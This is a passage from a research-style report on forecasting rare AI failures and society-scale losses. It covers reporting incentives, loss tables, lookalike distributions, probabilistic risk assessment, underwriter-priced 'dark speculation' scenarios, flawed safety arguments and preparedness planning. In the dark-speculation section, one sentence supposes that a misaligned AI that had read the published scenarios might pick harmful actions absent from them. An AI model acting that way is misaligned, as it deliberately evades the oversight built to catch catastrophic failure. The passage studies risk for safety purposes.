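The share of incidents that gets reported depends heavily on incentives. According to Wei and Heim, individuals and companies commonly cite legal uncertainty and fear of liability as top reasons for not reporting. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to submit reports if courts could not obtain them. Unclear or narrow rules also reduce reporting. Where US state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data, companies did not report breaches even when thieves had also taken the decryption key.

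The best-known success is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. It is run by NASA rather than by the airlines' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use them to punish anyone. NASA also runs a version for railroads, but only 23 of about 800 US railroad companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that the aviation model would transfer easily to AI, where developers compete intensely, have been reluctant to share technical information, and sell systems that can cause harm in many industries.

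A drop in reports is therefore not good evidence that a system has become safer. It could equally mean that people have become used to the problem, as pedestrians in Dhaka seem to have done, or that they fear the consequences of reporting it.

Reports are more useful for discovering kinds of failure, because a single credible report can show that a kind of near miss exists, regardless of the number of uses. A tail forecast lacks this information when its evaluation set is missing a rare kind of input. The developer can write new test queries based on the report, measure their elicitation probabilities and look for similar queries in past use.

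A random sample of logged queries is a better source for estimating rates than user reports, because the developer knows how many queries there were and does not depend on anyone to report them. Jones and colleagues suggest tracking the highest elicitation probability during deployment and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would also reduce distribution shift, since the data come from actual use. But a sample of a million queries will probably miss a type of query that occurs once in 100 million, and a user's report may then be the only sign of it before harm occurs.

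## Estimating society-scale losses with no record of past catastrophes

Even a perfectly accurate failure rate would not tell a government how much damage to expect from an AI system. Most failures hurt nobody, and a few could hurt very many people. An analyst also needs to know how often a failure leads to harm and how large the harm is:

expected annual loss = uses per year × failure rate × chance that a failure causes harm × average size of the harm

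The formula leaves out whether copies of a model tend to fail together. That tendency doesn't affect the average loss, but it can be the main factor in how likely extreme losses are.

### One failure rate, four levels of risk

Suppose a model answers a billion requests a year and fails on one in a million, an average of 1,000 failures a year. The table shows what this could mean under four sets of assumptions.

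| Assumptions | Expected annual loss | Average loss in the worst 1% of years |
|---|---|---|
| Shopping advice: 1 failure in 100 causes harm, costing $1,000 | $10,000 | $19,000 |
| Laboratory advice: 1 failure in 10 causes harm, costing $1 million | $100 million | $128 million |
| Laboratory advice with a shared flaw | $100 million | $10 billion |
| Laboratory advice with a rare disaster | $200 million | $10 billion |

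In the first two rows, failures are independent, so the total varies little from year to year. In the third row, 99 years out of 100 have no failures. In the remaining year, a faulty update makes every copy of the model fail in the same way, on 100,000 requests in total. The long-run failure rate is still one in a million, but someone who watched the model for a year would probably see no failures.

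In the last row, failures are independent again, but one harm in a million is a disaster that costs $1 trillion. Such a disaster happens about once in 10,000 years, yet it doubles the expected loss. Over the worst 0.01% of years, the average loss is about $1 trillion with the rare disaster and $10 billion with the shared flaw.

Insurers normally estimate these quantities from past claims, but none exist for AI catastrophes. Three papers from 2025 propose substitutes: data from similar hazards, structured expert judgment, and invented scenarios that underwriters then price.

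### Borrowing losses from similar hazards

Perrier (2025), in *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk*, starts from the fact that companies usually add AI to an existing process whose losses they already know. The method has six steps:

1. Divide the process into stages.
2. Fit a distribution of costs or delays to each stage as it works without AI.
3. For each stage that AI takes over, substitute a "lookalike" distribution from a comparable process, such as older warehouse robots. Add a small probability of an extreme loss from a heavy-tailed distribution.
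4. Specify how trouble at one stage affects the others.
5. Simulate the whole process many times and calculate its risk measures.
6. Compare the results for no AI, AI at some stages and AI at every stage.

As real data on the AI system arrive, the analyst refits the distributions and tests whether they still have the right shape.

Perrier's example is a delivery business that forecasts demand, picks goods in a warehouse and delivers them. The simulation uses two models of how these stages depend on one another. One is a copula, a formula that sets how strongly the stages' losses move together. The other is a Markov chain, in which each stage is working, in minor failure or in major failure, and moves between these states with set probabilities. The two models' losses are on different scales.

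| Model and use of AI | Mean | VaR, worst 5% | CVaR, worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copula, no AI | 13.0 | 42.8 | 50.5 |
| Copula, some AI | 10.9 | 37.8 | 44.8 |
| Copula, full AI | 11.8 | 30.6 | 63.1 |
| Markov chain, no AI | 39.6 | 91.4 | 129.8 |
| Markov chain, some AI | 40.4 | 127.6 | 165.6 |
| Markov chain, full AI | 43.9 | 166.6 | 210.8 |

With the copula, full automation lowers value at risk by 29% but raises conditional value at risk by 25%, so a manager who looked only at value at risk would miss the danger. Partial automation improves all three measures with the copula but worsens them with the Markov chain.

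Perrier chose the parameters by hand and did not check the results against a real business. The heavier tails under full automation mostly reflect the extreme losses that the model assumes. One of these assumptions also seems to be a mistake, because the AI forecaster's "extreme" errors are usually smaller than its ordinary ones. The extreme errors have a 2% chance of occurring and average 3.7, while the ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 10.

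The weakest assumption in borrowing a loss distribution from another hazard is that its tail resembles the tail for AI. Estimates of society-scale losses depend heavily on this assumption. Suppose an analyst borrows a power law for AI accidents that cost more than $1 billion. If the chance that such an accident costs more than x billion dollars is 1/x, one in 1,000 costs more than $1 trillion. If the chance is 1/x², one in a million does. Without data on AI accidents, the analyst has little basis for choosing between a hazard with the first tail and one with the second.

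### Probabilistic risk assessment

Engineers developed probabilistic risk assessment for systems that rarely fail but cause great damage when they do. For a nuclear plant, they list the sequences of events that could damage the reactor core and calculate the probability of each from the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. The approach became prominent during the Apollo program.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, explain why this does not carry over directly. Nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, and a capable system may find ways to cause harm that its designers never considered. Their version replaces the list of parts with a list of the system's characteristics, and replaces measured failure rates with broad bands of likelihood:

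1. The assessors choose one characteristic from a standard list. The list covers the system's capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its access to tools and surroundings, and the areas of life it could affect.
2. They hold the other characteristics fixed and ask what harm would become possible if this one were as strong as it could plausibly be.
3. They write out a chain of events from the system to the harm. They can work forward from a capability or backward from a disaster.
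4. They assign the harm one of six severity levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic, and place its likelihood in a band. They record their evidence and assumptions.
5. If members of a team disagree widely, they compare their reasoning and revise their estimates.
6. A spreadsheet combines all the scenarios into a report card for the system.

The inputs are test results, technical knowledge of the system and expert judgment. The outputs are the report card, a table of scenarios by severity and likelihood, and a log of the reasoning behind them.

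The framework explicitly covers correlated failures. In one example, an AI system makes biased diagnoses that each cause a small harm. The harms add up because many patients use the system, and they spread because other healthcare providers adopt similar models. Testing one copy at one hospital would miss most of this harm.

The method depends on experts putting unprecedented events in roughly the right band. Even modest uncertainty about each step in a chain of events produces great uncertainty about the whole chain. Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and the assessors believe that each has a probability between 1% and 10%, given that the earlier ones have occurred. The probability of the disaster is then between one in 10 billion and one in 100,000. A report card should show this range, because a single number would hide how little anyone knows.

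A report card also covers only the chains of events that the assessors thought of. Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately favor a rough look at many kinds of harm over a precise study of a few. When they published the framework, the spreadsheet was an early version in its first user tests, so its estimates had no track record. They presented it as a basis for future assessments.

### Dark speculation

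*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) focuses most on disasters that nobody has thought of. It takes its model from American terrorism insurance. In a 2024 exercise, the US government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive cesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the time of day and the wind direction. No such attack has ever happened, but an insurer can look up which buildings it covers in the affected area.

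For AI, they propose repeated rounds of the following procedure:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of one catastrophe, including who does what and in what order. Ideally, the story contains at least one point where someone could have prevented the outcome.
2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how often such an event would occur and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters make the same estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
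4. The agency multiplies each event's frequency by its average loss and adds up the results.
5. It publishes the story and the estimates, then writes another story. It stops when a further round would cost more than it is worth.

Suppose the underwriters expect one scenario once in 1,000 years at a cost of $50 billion, and another once in 100,000 years at a cost of $10 trillion. The expected losses are $50 million and $100 million a year, or $150 million in total. The standard deviation of the annual loss is about $32 billion, almost all of it from the second scenario, so the average alone would be a poor guide for a government.

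Separating writers from underwriters is meant to prevent exaggeration. A vivid story can make a disaster seem likely, and underwriters who did not write the story may find it easier to call the disaster nearly impossible. But Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that anxious underwriters could inflate the estimate enough to trigger an unjustified ban, in which case an analyst who had never heard the story might do better.

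The paper also compares its procedure with an analyst who does not speculate and notices each imagined risk only with some probability. If that probability is 20%, the analyst would expect a loss of $30 million a year in the example, $120 million less than the underwriters expect. The paper calls this difference a bias, but it is measured against the underwriters' estimate, not the true expected loss. If the underwriters' frequencies were ten times too high, the true expected loss would be $15 million a year, and the analyst's estimate would be closer to it.

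The procedure allows for errors in the estimated size of each loss, but its weakest assumption is that these errors average out to zero. Nobody can check this, because an imagined loss can't be compared with a real one. The basic model also treats catastrophes as independent, whereas a newly discovered weakness could lead to several attacks in a row. Carpenter and colleagues give formulas but no risk estimates for AI, and they say the best test of the idea would be to try it.

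The agency will fail to imagine some catastrophes, however many stories it writes. A misaligned AI system that had read the published stories might prefer harmful actions that do not appear in them. Carpenter and colleagues therefore suggest keeping some scenarios secret, although secrecy would make it harder for experts to share information.

### When the estimate may be wrong

All three methods could produce a very small probability of catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that nobody should take such a number at face value, because the reasoning behind it may contain a mistake. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument for the estimate is sound. Then

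P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A safety report gives only the probability of catastrophe if its argument is sound. Suppose this is one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the probability of catastrophe, making the total about 1,000 times the reported figure. A more detailed calculation that lowered the reported figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, while halving the chance of a flaw would almost halve it.

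Ord and colleagues separate errors in the theory, in the model that applies it to the case, and in the calculation. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Calculation errors are common even when lives are at stake. Hospital studies suggest that 1 to 2% of drug administrations involve a dosing error. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results had flaws.

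The main test case is the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth. One analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York estimated the risk from one such scenario at below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the estimated risk.

The safety case relied partly on the fact that natural collisions had not destroyed the Earth, but nobody would be around to observe it if they had. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out this gap after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected estimate of the risk was below one in a trillion per year, so the conclusion still held. This is a reason to think that P(X | not A) is often small, since a mistake in a proof of safety does not make the system dangerous.

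But that probability is the hardest to estimate. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues assume for illustration that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and they count the destruction of the Earth as 6.5 billion deaths. The second term, the chance that the safety argument is flawed and disaster follows, would then have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the chance of a flaw was only 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no good argument that it was. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) similarly concludes that the upper bound on the collider's risk mostly reflects the chance that its safety assessment is flawed. The risk would reach that bound only if a flawed assessment made disaster certain, so the bound is not a best estimate.

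The same reasoning applies to estimates based on a neural network's internal structure. In an earlier example, three internal conditions that seemed independent gave a failure probability of 10^-18. If there is a 1% chance that a common cause makes the true probability 10^-9, the overall probability is at least 10^-11, or 10 million times the original estimate.

A flawed argument could overstate a risk as well as understate it, but an estimate close to zero has almost no room to fall and a lot of room to rise. One objection is that this reasoning would rule out every action, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to end the world, so the two risks cancel out. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one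 in a billion is right, the probability is still about one in 10 million.

A second, independent argument for safety can reduce the risk of relying on a flawed one. If each of two independent arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if they share an assumption that has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 1 in 10,000. An analysis of black holes at the Large Hadron Collider combined several arguments for safety. It argued that any black holes would quickly evaporate, and that if they were stable, white dwarfs and neutron stars would not have survived as long as they have.

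### Using rough estimates to choose

Decision-makers often have to act on rough estimates. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) points out that the probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and come from experts' qualitative judgments. When doing nothing is one of the options, decision-makers have no alternative to using these probabilities.

Rough estimates can be enough to rank two options. If one plan's probability of catastrophe is between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, and the other's is between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, the first is safer even though both estimates are very uncertain. An error that affects both in the same way, such as overestimating both tail probabilities tenfold, does not change the ranking.

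Ranking options by estimated risk is less reliable when the estimates are tiny. Suppose two safety reports put the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion and one in 10 million, and possible flaws in their arguments add one in a million to each. The totals are 1.001 and 1.1 in a million, so the difference shrinks from a hundredfold to about 10%. If the first report's argument is twice as likely to be flawed, its total rises to 2.001 in a million and the order reverses. A regulator therefore learns more by comparing the quality of the arguments than by comparing the numbers. The regulator also can't tell from a ranking whether the safer option is safe enough.

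*Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. If the dispute is over whether the risk is 1% or 10%, a 1 in 1,000 chance of a hidden mistake hardly matters compared with the experts' judgment about the main scenarios.

### Prevention and preparedness

A developer can reduce the chance of a catastrophic failure, for example by testing a model before release. Governments and companies can also prepare to limit the damage if one occurs. Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include little about how organizations would work together in a crisis. Mengesha accepts that prevention matters most for existential risks, but thinks additional effort may now achieve more if spent on preparedness.

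Whether to spend more on prevention or on emergency planning depends on which would reduce the expected loss more. Suppose a failure that costs $100 billion has a 1% chance of happening each year, for an expected annual loss of $1 billion. If developers have already taken the cheap precautions, spending another $50 million on prevention might lower the chance only to 0.9%, which reduces the expected loss by $100 million a year. If there is no emergency plan yet, spending the same sum on one might reduce the damage by 20% and the expected loss by $200 million a year. But if developers hadn't taken the cheap precautions, and $50 million could halve the chance of failure, prevention would reduce the expected loss by $500 million a year.

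Preparedness also depends less on an accurate forecast. A team that can quickly shut down a model across several cloud providers is useful whether a faulty update or a criminal caused the emergency. Mengesha recommends testing plans against hundreds of possible futures instead of relying on one disputed probability.

Companies have little incentive to pay for this, because they would bear the costs while everyone would benefit. Fixed rules about when to act also limit their freedom, and false alarms damage their credibility. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a shared set of scenarios. They would specify what would trigger action, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would look for gaps and conflicts, and regular exercises would test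 the plans.

The proposal is based on comparisons with nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and other fields rather than on a trial with AI companies. Mengesha warns that organizations might file plans they cannot carry out, or treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation. As with dark speculation, the scenarios could also be the wrong ones.

The argument for preparedness is weakest for the most extreme harms, because nobody would be left to carry out an emergency plan after an event that killed everyone. In less extreme cases, a plan can shorten a power cut or slow an epidemic, and it may stop a failing system before the damage becomes irreversible.
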